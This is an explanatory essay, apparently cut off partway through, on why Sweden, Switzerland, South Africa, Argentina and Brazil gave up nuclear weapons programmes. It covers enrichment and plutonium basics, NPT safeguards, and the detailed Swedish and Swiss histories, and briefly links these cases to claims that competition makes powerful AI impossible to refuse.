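# States that gave up nuclear weapons programmes despite rivals, and what their inspections suggest for AI

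## What does it mean to give up nuclear weapons, and how far had each state gone?

Nuclear reversal is a state's decision to stop or dismantle nuclear weapons work it has begun. *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) lists some thirty-one countries that have at least looked into building a bomb since the late 1930s. Seventeen of them launched a weapons programme (sixteen in another summary of the paper), and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. Nine of those ten still have them. The tenth, South Africa, built a small arsenal and then dismantled it. Sweden, Switzerland, Argentina and Brazil stopped at different points before building a weapon.

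How far a programme had gone affects what a government loses by ending it and what outsiders can inspect afterwards. A government that dismantles finished warheads loses weapons it paid for and leaves material that inspectors can weigh, while one that drops a plan on paper loses little and leaves little to inspect.

### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In practice, this means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium.

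Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, with less than one per cent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, now usually by spinning uranium gas in fast centrifuges. Most power reactors need only a few per cent, while a weapon takes about 90 per cent. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) contrasts that level with the 20 per cent at which a secret Argentine plant was working when it was revealed in 1983.

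The gap between 20 and 90 per cent enrichment is narrower than it looks. Natural uranium has about 139 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. Reactor fuel at 4 per cent has 24, and uranium at 20 per cent has only 4. A plant that has reached 20 per cent has therefore removed nearly all of the uranium-238, which is why a civilian enrichment plant worries neighbouring states even when its owner is telling the truth about it.

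Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. The state then has to remove the used fuel and chemically separate the plutonium, which is called reprocessing. Ordinary "light-water" reactors run on enriched uranium, which a small state would usually have to buy. Reactors that use heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen) can run on natural uranium, so their owner needs no enrichment plant or foreign supplier of enriched fuel. Sweden chose heavy water with this independence in mind, as Jonter (2019) recounts in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*. It had low-grade uranium deposits of its own, and strict American export controls made imports look unpromising, especially for a buyer who meant to use the uranium in weapons.

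Both routes require large, expensive industrial plants, which are the bottleneck. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear security, writes in the magazine Asterisk that the knowledge of how a bomb works did not stay secret for long, and that the limiting factor is the highly enriched uranium or plutonium. In Sweden, for example, defence researchers had concluded by 1955 that they could make a weapon if they had access to plutonium. Thirteen years later, the country still had no reprocessing plant to separate any and no secure supply of heavy water.

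Inspectors measure nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is the approximate amount from which the possibility of making one bomb cannot be excluded. In the glossary table reproduced by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, it is 8 kilograms of plutonium (about half a litre as metal) or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. For natural uranium, which a state would still have to enrich, the figure is 10 tonnes. These are thresholds for inspectors, and a bomb designer would use different ones. *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, notes that the figures allow for losses in conversion and manufacture, and points to a caution in the glossary against confusing them with critical masses.

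### What the NPT and its inspectors require

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to work towards disarmament. *Neutral Europe and the Creation of the Nonproliferation Regime* (Lottaz and Iwama, 2024) describes this bargain.

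Under Article II of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, each non-nuclear member agrees not to receive nuclear weapons or control over them from anyone, not to manufacture or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek or accept help in making them. The same prohibitions cover "other nuclear explosive devices", so a state cannot avoid them by saying its device is for civilian work such as digging canals. Article III also requires these members to accept safeguards, which are the records, measurements, seals, cameras and inspections used to check that nuclear material is not going into weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna runs the safeguards.

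Under a basic safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear materials and facilities, and inspectors check what it has declared, so they can miss what it hides. According to Robichaud's essay in Asterisk, the IAEA discovered in the 1990s that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a hidden weapons programme. The agency responded with an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and quicker access, but only in states that choose to accept it. Robichaud counted 140 such states.

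The rules also differ between states. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. In India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, its inspectors check only particular items and facilities. In the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, they inspect selected plants under voluntary offer agreements.

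Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars non-nuclear members from making or acquiring nuclear weapons. It does not mention research, enrichment or reprocessing, and members may enrich and reprocess for peaceful purposes under inspection. A state can therefore comply fully with the treaty and still come within what Robichaud calls "a screw's turn" of a weapon. Its signature alone is little evidence of how close it is, or was, to having one.

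These rules were also new or absent when the five states made their choices. Sweden and Switzerland had studied the bomb for two decades before there was a treaty to sign. South Africa, Argentina and Brazil stayed outside it throughout their nuclear work. Argentina joined only in 1995, and Brazil in 1998.

### From study to weapon

A state's progress towards nuclear weapons can be divided into four stages: exploring, hedging, launching a programme and acquiring a weapon. Bleek's counts already cover all of these except hedging.

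The lowest stage is studying a weapon. Physicists and officers work out what building a bomb would require, what it would cost and how the army would use it. Switzerland began at this stage in 1946, when the government set up a commission, attached to the defence ministry, to study the civilian and military uses of atomic energy.

Hedging means keeping the ability to build a weapon soon without deciding to build one. A civilian nuclear industry suits this well, because the same reactors and chemical plants can serve a weapons programme. Political scientists disagree about whether hedging counts as pursuing a weapon. Narang (2016), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, classes it as one of four strategies by which states pursue the bomb, though a hedging government would more likely say that it had not yet decided whether to pursue one.

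Above hedging comes a programme that the government has ordered, with a finished weapon as its stated aim, and above that the weapon itself.

The rungs rank governments' decisions, which do not always match the equipment they have. A hedger with a big nuclear industry may be closer to a bomb than a government that has ordered one but has only a laboratory. Outsiders can photograph a reactor, but photographs cannot show that a cabinet has postponed a decision. Governments also have good reasons to obscure which rung they are on. In 1958 the Swedish government drew up two research plans, one for building a nuclear device and one for protecting the country against other countries' weapons. Parliament paid for the protection plan. A committee of the ruling party then ruled out research aimed directly at manufacture, but defence researchers went on studying weapons design and estimating production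 costs. Jonter concludes that "protection research" served in practice as a cover for preparations, so Sweden was hedging while officially only studying.

### The five states compared

The table places the five states on this ladder. Its column of rivals starts from Monteiro and Debs, who searched the historical literature on each case for adversaries. They count a country as an adversary only if the state itself saw it as an independent, direct threat serious enough to warrant a bomb, so dislike or competition alone does not qualify.

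| State | Rival it feared | Furthest point reached | Year it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Soviet Union | Hedging: reactors and design studies, but no reprocessing plant and no order to build | 1968 |
| Switzerland | No single regional rival; feared a war between East and West, with the Soviet Union as the likely attacker | Study, with the option held open | 1969 |
| South Africa | Angola, backed by the Soviet Union | Finished weapons (six) | 1989 |
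| Argentina | Disputed: Brazil in many accounts, nobody according to Monteiro and Debs | Hedging at least: enrichment and reprocessing; whether it wanted a bomb is disputed | 1990 |
| Brazil | Disputed: Argentina in many accounts, nobody according to Monteiro and Debs | Hedging at least: enrichment; whether it wanted a bomb is disputed | 1990 |

The five states gave up quite different things. Only South Africa had nuclear weapons. Monteiro and Debs date its first to 1979, and Robichaud dates the end of the arsenal to 1989, so it was a nuclear power for about ten years. Monteiro and Debs code Angola as its rival, rather than the much stronger Soviet Union, because they judge that Moscow threatened South Africa only through the Angolan movement it armed.

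Switzerland is the weakest case of rivalry because it was on friendly terms with its neighbours and the United States. Its officers feared being caught in somebody else's war, with the danger coming from the east. Switzerland also sits lowest on the ladder. Its government declared in 1958 that it was willing to explore nuclear arms, and it wanted to keep the option afterwards. But in 1965 the defence ministry recognised that it lacked the expertise to develop a weapon, as Benno Zogg relates in his chapter of Lottaz and Iwama's book.

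Argentina and Brazil are the hardest to classify, because historians dispute whether either ever sought the bomb. Robichaud lists both among states with active weapons programmes. Monteiro and Debs find little or no evidence that either country feared the other enough to want the bomb, and they quote the historian Carlo Patti's judgement that Brazil's aim was "to have the capability to produce it", which is close to a definition of hedging. The two countries' later decision to inspect each other is a precedent either way, but it is more remarkable if they were real nuclear rivals, because inspections would then have been harder to agree on.

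The end dates also depend on which event is counted. Jonter treats Sweden's signing of the NPT in August 1968 as the formal end of its programme, while Monteiro and Debs date the end to 1969. Cole, in *Atomic Bombast*, puts the decision in 1972 and calls it more of a moratorium than a permanent ban, since Sweden kept the technical ability to change its mind. Switzerland signed the treaty in 1969, gave up the nuclear option in its defence policy in 1973, ratified the treaty in 1977, and closed its last working group on the subject in 1988. The table uses the year of signature for both countries, because that is when each first made a commitment to other states. For Argentina and Brazil it uses the joint declaration of November 1990, in which their presidents renounced nuclear tests and promised to draft an agreement on mutual inspection.

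"Giving up" nuclear weapons covers several acts, and a state may do some without the others. South Africa destroyed its weapons. Sweden and Switzerland, which had not built any, promised not to. Argentina and Brazil gave up secrecy and the right to test but kept much of the technology. According to Monteiro and Debs, Brazil had mastered everything needed to produce nuclear energy on its own by the time it joined the NPT. A promise from a state in that position is about as reliable as the checks on whether it is kept.

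People who study artificial intelligence are interested in these states because of a claim often made in their field, that competition makes a powerful technology impossible to refuse, since anyone who holds back loses to those who do not. Robichaud quotes a version of this claim from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in 2019 paraphrased the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as saying that "technology happens because it is possible". Many more states could have built the bomb than did. Whether that counts against the claim depends on how close each state was to building one and how much it had to fear from a rival that might go ahead.

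## Why did Sweden drop its nuclear weapons programme?

Sweden was neutral, so no ally had promised to defend it, and its officers prepared for a Soviet invasion. It had much of what it needed to build a bomb, including uranium, capable physicists and an aircraft industry that designed its own fighters. Its researchers worked on nuclear weapons for more than twenty years. No government ordered a bomb during that time, but none ruled one out until 1968.

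### Plutonium as a by-product of power stations

On 17 August 1945, eleven days after the bombing of Hiroshima, Sweden's military command asked its new research institute, FOA, for an account of the atomic bomb. By the next summer, 54 researchers were working on the subject, half of them from outside the institute. *Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter, 2001) uses FOA's declassified files to reconstruct what followed.

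In December 1945 Gustaf Ljunggren, FOA's head of chemistry, proposed that Sweden build reactors for energy and take plutonium from them if it wanted weapons. This idea shaped the whole programme. It reversed the American approach, in which bombs came first and civilian nuclear power was a spin-off. A small country with few physicists could then run one programme instead of two, and it could put off the decision about the bomb without wasting the money. In 1947 the state set up AB Atomenergi to develop reactors, and two years later the company and FOA agreed to share their results in confidence.

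The arrangement's weakness was that Sweden could not build a bomb until the civilian reactors were ready, and could build one only if the civilian engineers kept choosing reactors that suited a weapons programme.

Swedish planners at first looked to two heavy-water power reactors for weapons plutonium, since these could run on Swedish uranium. Ågesta, south of Stockholm, started up in 1963, and Marviken, near Norrköping, was due in 1967. To get good weapons plutonium from a power reactor, operators have to take the fuel out early, because the longer it stays in, the more plutonium-240 it contains, and that isotope makes a weapon unreliable. FOA, the defence research institute, wanted no more than 2 per cent plutonium-240. In 1961 a working party under the supreme commander calculated that Ågesta could yield 18 to 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for two weapons, if its operators changed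 the fuel twice as often as usual. But Ågesta's 26 tons of heavy water came from the United States, and using it for weapons would have broken a 1956 cooperation agreement.

### A weapon against an invasion

In 1952 the head of the air force became the first senior officer to call publicly for Swedish nuclear weapons. The supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, followed in 1954 with an official defence plan. According to Jonter, Swedlund thought the weapons would be useful mainly against an invading force, though they might also deter an invasion.

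FOA's designs fitted that purpose. In 1950 its head of physics, Torsten Magnusson, could only estimate that a bomb contained between 10 and 50 kilograms of plutonium. After American scientists released new data at a conference in Geneva in 1955, FOA cut its estimate to 6 kilograms. It now planned a weapon of about 100 kilograms that an aircraft, a torpedo or even a gun could deliver. When the head of the army asked how narrow a nuclear shell could be, FOA answered 15 centimetres. The aircraft maker Saab was designing a bomber that could have carried heavy nuclear bombs over Soviet territory, but that project ended in 1957. Military planners also gave a lower priority to missiles that could reach across the Baltic.

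Soviet officials warned Sweden that no nuclear deterrent could be neutral. Cole found that Swedish leaders came to fear that having nuclear weapons would make the country a more likely target in a war between East and West. In 1962, military planners accepted that the weapons carried some risk but argued that a nation unwilling to run any risk had "no option but subjugation".

### How the government put off the decision

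Tage Erlander, prime minister from 1946 to 1969, at first favoured the bomb. He had studied physics at university and read scientific papers on the subject. His difficulty was that the bomb divided his Social Democratic party. Some leading members wanted it, while the party's women's federation, under Inga Thorsson, became the weapon's strongest opponent.

In February 1956 Erlander asked the party's board to wait. He argued that Sweden did not yet know enough to build a bomb, and that a Swedish decision might complicate the disarmament talks between Washington and Moscow. Jonter points out that waiting helped both sides, since supporters could continue the technical preparations while opponents campaigned. The board postponed the matter until 1958. Thorsson and a cabinet minister, Ulla Lindström, walked out in protest.

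In 1958 parliament compromised by funding only "protection research". This postponed the decision again, and the plan parliament chose was not much smaller than the one it rejected. FOA had estimated that weapons research would take 395 people and about 120 million kronor, and that protection research would take 283 people and 100 million. In 1960 the government told FOA in writing not to gather technical or economic information for making weapons. That summer AB Atomenergi completed detailed, costed studies of a plutonium factory, which FOA had requested the year before. From 1962 the government left the ban out of its instructions.

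Swedes later argued about whether anyone had been deceived. The journalist Christer Larsson, in *Build a Bomb!*, a 1985 exposé for the magazine Ny Teknik, reported that a small circle around Erlander had hidden the weapons work from parliament and the public. Olof Forssberg, a defence ministry lawyer who led the official inquiry, answered in 1987 that FOA had always kept to the rules. Jonter disagrees with both men. He concludes that FOA overstepped its limits a few times between 1958 and 1962, and the dates of the plutonium factory studies support this. He also thinks that ministers knew, which is a reasonable inference because the defence minister was closely involved in the planning. Members of parliament's defence committee had the right to see the secret papers, but most members of parliament did not know about them.

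### How close did Sweden come?

FOA and the military estimated several times how long a weapon would take to build and what it would cost. The estimates below come from the files that Jonter used.

| Date of estimate | What the planners had in mind | Time to the first weapon | Cost in kronor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 5 to 10 bombs a year | About 8 years, probably more | 450 million |
| 1955 | 3 a year | 8 to 10 years, perhaps 2 fewer in a hurry | 250 million to build, 30 million a year to run |
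| 1958 | A prototype | About 7 years (1966) | 120 million for research |
| 1962 | 100 weapons | About 10 years (1972) | 1,115 to 1,988 million, with aircraft or missiles |
| 1965 | 100 weapons | 5.5 years | 1,950 million, with aircraft or missiles |

Between 1958 and 1962, the expected date for Swedish nuclear weapons slipped by six years because the civilian reactors were late. The expected wait had shortened again by 1965, when planners had given up on sharing a reactor with the power industry and assumed Sweden would build one only to produce plutonium.

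Sweden had very little nuclear material. FOA used about 0.7 kilograms of plutonium over the life of the programme, mostly on loan from another European country, while a single weapon needed 6 kilograms. According to Forssberg, none of it was of weapons quality. FOA had learned to make plutonium metal, but only about a gram at a time. Its stock of natural uranium was 20 kilograms. AB Atomenergi held further material for its own research. Detailed records began only in 1956, so nobody can reconstruct how much uranium the researchers used before then.

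The design work was further along. By 1962 the planners thought they understood a weapon of 5 to 50 kilotons well enough to predict roughly how it would behave, although they could not describe the explosion in detail. (The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.)

Estimates of how close Sweden came to a bomb differ widely. Larsson claimed that in 1965 it was six months away. Jonter rejects this because Sweden still lacked the reprocessing plant and much of the heavy water. Yet he also says Sweden could probably have produced a weapon within two years, which is hard to reconcile with his own evidence. In 1965 the military estimated that it would take five and a half years, and planners had earlier allowed four years for the reprocessing plant alone. Jonter (2010) settles on "within a few years" in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, which fits the files better.

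### Cheap American fuel

At the end of the 1950s the United States lowered the price of enriched uranium. Buyers had to accept American inspection and promise not to use the uranium for weapons. This was a good offer for AB Atomenergi, which wanted to produce electricity cheaply, and Swedish officials soon expected the Marviken reactor to start on American fuel.

This ruined the plan to get plutonium from power stations. With American fuel in its core, Marviken would be open to American inspectors and useless for weapons. Officials considered switching it to Swedish uranium later, but that would have cost far more and caused delays, and they doubted they could hide the switch.

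Swedish researchers suspected that the low price was meant to have this effect. In January 1963 Jan Rydberg, FOA's leading plutonium chemist, raised this suspicion with Glenn Seaborg, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Seaborg denied any political motive, then asked whether Sweden was planning a bomb. Rydberg told him that Sweden had no bomb programme, but that protection research would be useful if it ever wanted one.

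The evidence for a deliberate American policy is fairly good. In 1960 the National Security Council, which advises the American president, decided to try to keep Sweden from acquiring nuclear weapons. Jonter treated this motive as probable in 2001 and as established in 2019. Whatever the American motive, AB Atomenergi had no reason to pay extra for Swedish fuel to keep open the option of a bomb that parliament had never ordered.

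By 1965 the civilian programme took no account of military needs, so a bomb would require a separate reactor. Commanders proposed preparing for such a reactor and storing heavy water and uranium, at a cost of about 50 million kronor. The government rejected the proposal in its 1966 budget. Jonter dates the programme's practical end to this decision, two years before Sweden signed the NPT.

By then, AB Atomenergi had bought land for a reprocessing plant at Sannäs, on the west coast. Folkkampanjen, a Swedish anti-nuclear campaign, reports that much of the money came from the military, and partly credits local protesters with stopping the plant in 1970. The protesters may have helped to stop a civilian plant, but the weapons plan had ended four years earlier.

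Parliament accepted in 1968 that nuclear weapons were not in Sweden's interest. The government signed the NPT that August and ratified it in January 1970. FOA, the defence research institute, moved people and equipment into materials research, and by 1972 it had closed and decontaminated its plutonium laboratory. The last 7 kilograms of heavy water were poured down the drain. Some of FOA's weapons researchers went on to work on disarmament.

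Sweden later gave the IAEA an account of this history. Although the Additional Protocol, which Sweden signed in 1998, does not require states to declare past activities, the Swedish nuclear regulator, SKI, commissioned Jonter's study and a second volume, *Nuclear Weapons Research in Sweden*, on the links between civilian and military work. It attached both to the country's declaration. SKI wanted to show that the weapons research was over, so it was not a disinterested sponsor. Still, the history it commissioned was more critical of FOA than the government's own inquiry had been.

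### The party and the public

American fuel explains why Sweden lost its cheap route to a bomb in the 1960s, but not why it had not already decided in the 1950s, when the military was united and the prime minister was sympathetic.

Public opinion cannot explain the decision either. Jonter reports a 1957 poll in which 40 per cent of Swedes favoured nuclear weapons, 36 per cent opposed them and 24 per cent were unsure. Erlander had asked for a delay in 1956 because his party was divided and he feared a split. A fairly small group within the governing party was able to delay a weapon that more Swedes favoured than opposed.

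Opponents used the delay to build a national campaign, which began in 1958 with a petition signed by twenty-one writers, academics and church leaders. The organisers barred communists from speaking for it so that nobody could dismiss it as Soviet propaganda. Trade unions, churches and temperance societies joined the opposition. The foreign minister, Östen Undén, pressed for disarmament at the United Nations, which made a Swedish bomb increasingly awkward to defend. By 1965, 17 per cent of Swedes favoured building the bomb, 69 per cent were against and 14 per cent were unsure.

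While plutonium was a by-product of power stations, ministers could keep the option of a bomb open without asking much of voters. To revive the programme after 1965, they would have had to ask parliament for a reactor whose only purpose was to make bombs. By the second of the two polls, opponents outnumbered supporters by four to one. Because the polls were eight years apart, they cannot show when opinion turned or how far politicians influenced it.

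Erlander had also changed his mind by then. He began to have doubts in 1957, and in 1961 he told Undén that nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable. Jonter finds it hard to imagine the reversal without Erlander's management of the issue. A prime minister who forced a vote in 1956 might have got a different result.

### Could Sweden afford it?

Cole judges that Sweden could not afford a welfare state, strong conventional forces and nuclear weapons all at once. But in 1962 the military's planners calculated that 100 weapons would take only 5 per cent of the defence budget if Sweden acquired them between 1965 and 1975, or 2.7 per cent if it spread the work over about fifteen years. They concluded that other weapons would not suffer much.

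These planners wanted the bomb, so they may have underestimated its cost. But the programme would have had to cost several times their estimate to be unaffordable for a country that was designing its own jet fighters. The more serious problem was whose budget would pay for it. The army and the navy expected most of the nuclear money to go to the air force, while air force officers worried that nuclear weapons would take money from a new fighter.

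The Kennedy administration moved away from the doctrine of answering an attack with massive nuclear strikes, and Swedish officers began to rethink what nuclear weapons were for. In 1965 Sweden's supreme commander called the bomb a political question and asked only for research money. The armed forces, once the programme's main supporters, were no longer willing to push for it.

### Did Sweden expect the United States to defend it?

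A neutral state may not need a bomb if it believes that a nuclear power will come to its aid, and there is some evidence that Swedish officers believed this. Military cooperation with the United States deepened in the late 1950s, and Sweden received permission to buy and build American missiles. The National Security Council wrote in 1960 that if the Soviet bloc attacked Sweden alone, the United States should "be prepared to come to the assistance of Sweden" as part of a NATO or United Nations response. Jonter thinks that the Swedish command noticed the change in American attitude and took it to mean that American nuclear weapons now protected Sweden. Cole also finds this belief among the Swedes in *Sweden Without the Bomb* (1994) and calls it "a most astonishing logic" for a country outside the alliance.

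The argument against this explanation is that believing the United States would help was a poor substitute for a guarantee. Jonter found no evidence that Washington ever told the Swedish government it intended to help. The wording was also vague, since assistance need not be nuclear and being prepared to help is not a promise to do so. The missiles reassured Sweden but also gave Washington leverage over it, because a country that depends on American weapons has more to lose by defying American policy.

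The officers' conduct is better evidence than the document. In 1962, two years after the council's decision, military planners still recommended nuclear weapons for Sweden unless there was an international ban. In 1965 commanders were still asking to store heavy water and uranium. If they expected the Americans to protect them, they did not trust that protection enough to give up the option of a bomb. Erlander said he worried that a bomb would attract an attack, which is a reason to reject the bomb whether or not the Americans had promised protection.

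The belief probably mattered most at the end. Officers and Conservative politicians had already lost over money, fuel and votes, and the belief let them accept that defeat without feeling they had left the country undefended.

### The debate since Sweden joined NATO

Sweden joined NATO in 2024, gaining by treaty the defence commitment that its Cold War officers could only hope for. The debate since then has been about whether the United States would honour that commitment, and what Europeans should do if it did not.

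In October 2025, Sweden's chief of defence, General Michael Claesson, denied reports that the country might restart its nuclear weapons programme. He told Allen (2025), in *Sweden's Top General Sets Record Straight on Rumors Over Nuclear Weapons Program*, that there was "no plan to restart that right now".

In an opinion piece for the Spectator, Johan Wennstrom reported that the most popular proposal for nuclear protection was for French or British weapons to cover the whole European Union, an idea that Ebba Busch supported as deputy prime minister. The defence analyst David Carlqvist proposed a shared Nordic arsenal. Wennstrom considers both ideas stopgaps and wants Sweden to revive its own programme because, he argues, a small country can rely only on weapons it controls. An opinion piece in International Policy Digest argues that Sweden can be secure without its own nuclear weapons if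 it strengthens its conventional forces and keeps access to its allies' nuclear guarantees. Both articles are advocacy, and neither is evidence that a Swedish government is considering a bomb.

To start a new programme, Sweden would also have to break the NPT or leave it. The reactors that the old plan relied on are no longer available, as Ågesta closed in 1974 and Marviken never went into operation. Sweden's first large commercial reactor came into service at Oskarshamn in 1972, according to the magazine Universitetsläraren. It was a light-water reactor, and weapons-grade plutonium is harder to get from the used fuel of that type.

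## Why did Switzerland never build the bomb it studied?

Switzerland was neutral too, and its officers also prepared for a Soviet attack. In 1958 its government declared that the army needed the most effective weapons, including nuclear ones, and it never withdrew the declaration. In 1962 Swiss voters rejected a ban on nuclear weapons. Yet Switzerland never began to build a bomb. A small committee was still studying the option in 1988, eleven years after the country had ratified the NPT.

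### A secret order and ten tons of uranium

On 5 November 1945 the defence minister, Karl Kobelt, held a conference in Bern that founded the Study Commission on Atomic Energy. Paul Scherrer, a physics professor in Zurich with good American contacts, headed it. During the war he had invited the German physicist Werner Heisenberg to lecture in Zurich and introduced him to an American agent, who was there to learn how far the German bomb project had got. Stussi-Lauterburg, a government historian with access to internal files, judges in *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament* (1996) that no other small state was scientifically better prepared for the nuclear age.

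Historians have two versions of what Kobelt asked the commission to do. The Swiss National Museum's *The Swiss atomic bomb* (2019) quotes an order to "strive to develop a Swiss bomb" from confidential guidelines of February 1946. The text of Kobelt's *Richtlinien für die Arbeiten der SKA auf militärischem Gebiet* contains no such order. In that version, he wanted to know what other countries were building, how thick a shelter roof had to be, and whether atomic energy could drive rockets. The two may be different drafts. Kobelt told parliament in 1946 that nobody was planning nuclear weapons. Stussi-Lauterburg calls this "a rather liberal interpretation" of the secret instructions, so an order like the one the museum quotes probably existed.

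The state also bought about ten tonnes of natural uranium from Belgium, had it refined at British plants, and kept tonnes of it at a gunpowder factory in Wimmis. Officials marked their papers on the uranium secret, although a member of parliament described the purchase in a popular magazine in 1958. Ten tonnes of natural uranium is one significant quantity, but Switzerland could not yet turn it into fissile material.

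### The declaration of 1958

After Soviet tanks crushed the Hungarian uprising in November 1956, Swiss officers began to press harder for nuclear weapons. In March 1957 the chief of the general staff, Louis de Montmollin, convened a second commission to study how Switzerland might acquire them, and forbade its members to discuss the subject with outsiders. The commission recommended that the country prepare to acquire nuclear weapons.

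Most senior officers wanted a weapon for the battlefield, but the air force commander, Etienne Primault, wanted one that could also threaten Moscow. He told the national defence commission in November 1957 that an aircraft such as the French Mirage could carry atomic bombs there, and that an enemy would then have to expect attacks on its own country as well as on its troops at the Rhine. At the same meeting, Montmollin argued that the army might have to use nuclear weapons even where Swiss civilians would suffer considerable harm. When the government released its secret papers, The Independent reported that the army would have been prepared to drop the bomb on Swiss territory.

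The Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, issued its declaration on 11 July 1958. *Swiss army to get atomic weapons* (2016), The Guardian's reprint of a dispatch from Geneva that day, began by reporting that Switzerland had decided to equip its army with atomic weapons. It also reported that no nuclear power would sell any, and that a government spokesman thought issuing them to troops was a matter "for the distant future". In August the Federal Council explained that it had decided only to keep studying the question. The declaration's wording supports this milder reading, because it instructed the defence ministry only to continue its enquiries and report back.

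In October Rudolf Bindschedler, the foreign ministry's chief lawyer, told the Swedish ambassador that Switzerland would acquire nuclear weapons only if the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could no longer keep their monopoly. France broke that monopoly with its first test in February 1960. A month later the new chief of the general staff, Jakob Annasohn, asked permission to seek commercial offers from all three older nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, the army's most likely enemy. He also wanted to propose joint trials to France and Sweden. The Federal Council refused, and ruled that nobody could make such enquiries without a new decision from the Council.

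### What the voters decided

Swiss citizens who collect enough signatures can force a national vote on an amendment to the constitution. The amendment passes only if both a majority of voters and a majority of cantons, the country's member states, accept it. Opponents of the bomb forced two such votes.

The first amendment would have banned making, importing, transporting across the country, storing or using atomic weapons of any kind, or their components, on Swiss territory. Supporters called nuclear defence collective suicide and said a bomb would make a small country a target. Opponents thought a ban premature, since small, "clean" bombs might soon be possible. On 1 April 1962 voters rejected the ban by 537,138 to 286,895. Bolliger (2010), in *Die Mehrheit in der Deutschschweiz verhindert ein Atomwaffenverbot*, puts the vote in favour at 34.8 per cent on a turnout of 55.6 per cent. French-speaking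 Neuchâtel, Vaud and Geneva and Italian-speaking Ticino accepted the ban, while every German-speaking canton rejected it.

The Social Democrats, who were split over the ban as their Swedish counterparts were over the bomb, had drafted a milder proposal. It would have required a popular vote before any decision to equip the army with atomic weapons (Swiss Federal Assembly, 1963). The government objected that voters could not judge the matter without military secrets, which it could not publish. On 26 May 1963 voters rejected this proposal too, by 451,238 to 274,061. Bolliger (2010) notes in *Das Volk überlässt den Entscheid über die atomare Bewaffnung dem Parlament* that the yes share, 37.8 per cent, was slightly higher than the ban's, although fewer people had voted yes. The four cantons that had backed the ban also backed this proposal, as did the city canton of Basel.

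Voters were not asked in either ballot whether Switzerland should have the bomb. A voter could reject the ban as premature without wanting the weapon, especially since the Federal Council had said in 1961 that it saw no acceptable way to get one and that no decision was near. The votes left the choice with parliament, which decided on armaments, and the government never asked it for a bomb. The 1962 result still encouraged military planners, and their most intensive work followed.

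### Fifty bombs, then four hundred

In November 1963 a group of experts concluded in a 58-page study that Switzerland could produce nuclear weapons itself. The general staff's planners then estimated the cost, and in 1968 they drew up a larger plan. Stussi-Lauterburg gives the figures.

| Date of estimate | What the planners had in mind | Years of spending | Cost in francs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Weapons from highly enriched uranium | 35 | 720 million, including 20 million for initial research |
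| 1963 | Weapons from plutonium | 27 | 2,100 million |
| 1968 | 400 warheads for aircraft and missiles, from enriched uranium | 15 | 100 to 175 million a year, or about 1,500 to 2,600 million in all |

In May 1964, between these estimates, the planners set their first requirement at 50 aircraft bombs of 60 to 100 kilotons, each at least four times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Eugen Studer, who ran the planning staff, proposed testing in underground caverns, somewhere in Switzerland where the army could seal off everything within two or three kilometres.

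The uranium plan of 1963 looked affordable. It would have cost about 21 million francs a year, and less in total than the 871 million the government had requested in 1961 for 100 Mirage fighters, which were to carry the bombs. But the plan required an enrichment plant, and Switzerland had no working technology for one. In April 1964 Annasohn was still asking for money to search for uranium in Switzerland and to study centrifuges.

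### The Mirage affair

On 24 April 1964 Annasohn asked for 20 million francs over three years. The same day, the Federal Council told parliament that the Mirages would cost another 576 million francs, an increase of two-thirds over the original price. (Stussi-Lauterburg also gives 567 million.) Parliament set up the modern Swiss state's first commission of inquiry, which reported in September that the government had misled parliament. The order shrank from 100 aircraft to 57, and Annasohn and Primault left their posts.

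The Federal Council answered Annasohn's request on 5 June. In place of the 20 million francs, it let the general staff employ one specialist.

Stussi-Lauterburg regards the Mirage affair as the turning point. The overrun discredited the people who had estimated the bomb's price, though it did not prove the bomb too expensive. If the uranium plan had overrun as badly as the Mirages, it would have cost about 1,200 million francs instead of 720 million. The project's secrecy made the loss of trust worse. Paul Schmid, the expert who drafted its programme of work, complained that it was against his character to lie constantly about what he was doing. Annasohn agreed and wanted to tell the public, but the ministers did not pursue the idea.

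The scandal probably made the cabinet more reluctant, but it had already refused in 1960 to let its officers even ask for prices. Afterwards the government kept limiting the work through small decisions. In October 1965 ministers agreed that civilian nuclear energy came first, and three months later they handed the initiative to the ministry for transport and energy. In 1967 the general staff wanted a nuclear working group that would grow from 15 to 52 full-time members over five years. Nello Celio, the new defence minister, allowed two or three people. He moved to the finance ministry in July 1968, and the following year its officials cut 1.5 million francs for uranium centrifuges from the 1970 budget.

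### The reactor at Lucens

Swiss industry had meanwhile spent a decade developing its own heavy-water reactor, in a cavern at Lucens in the canton of Vaud. A fuel element exploded there on 21 January 1969 and contaminated the whole cavern, according to the publisher Chronos Verlag. Crews took years to clean it up.

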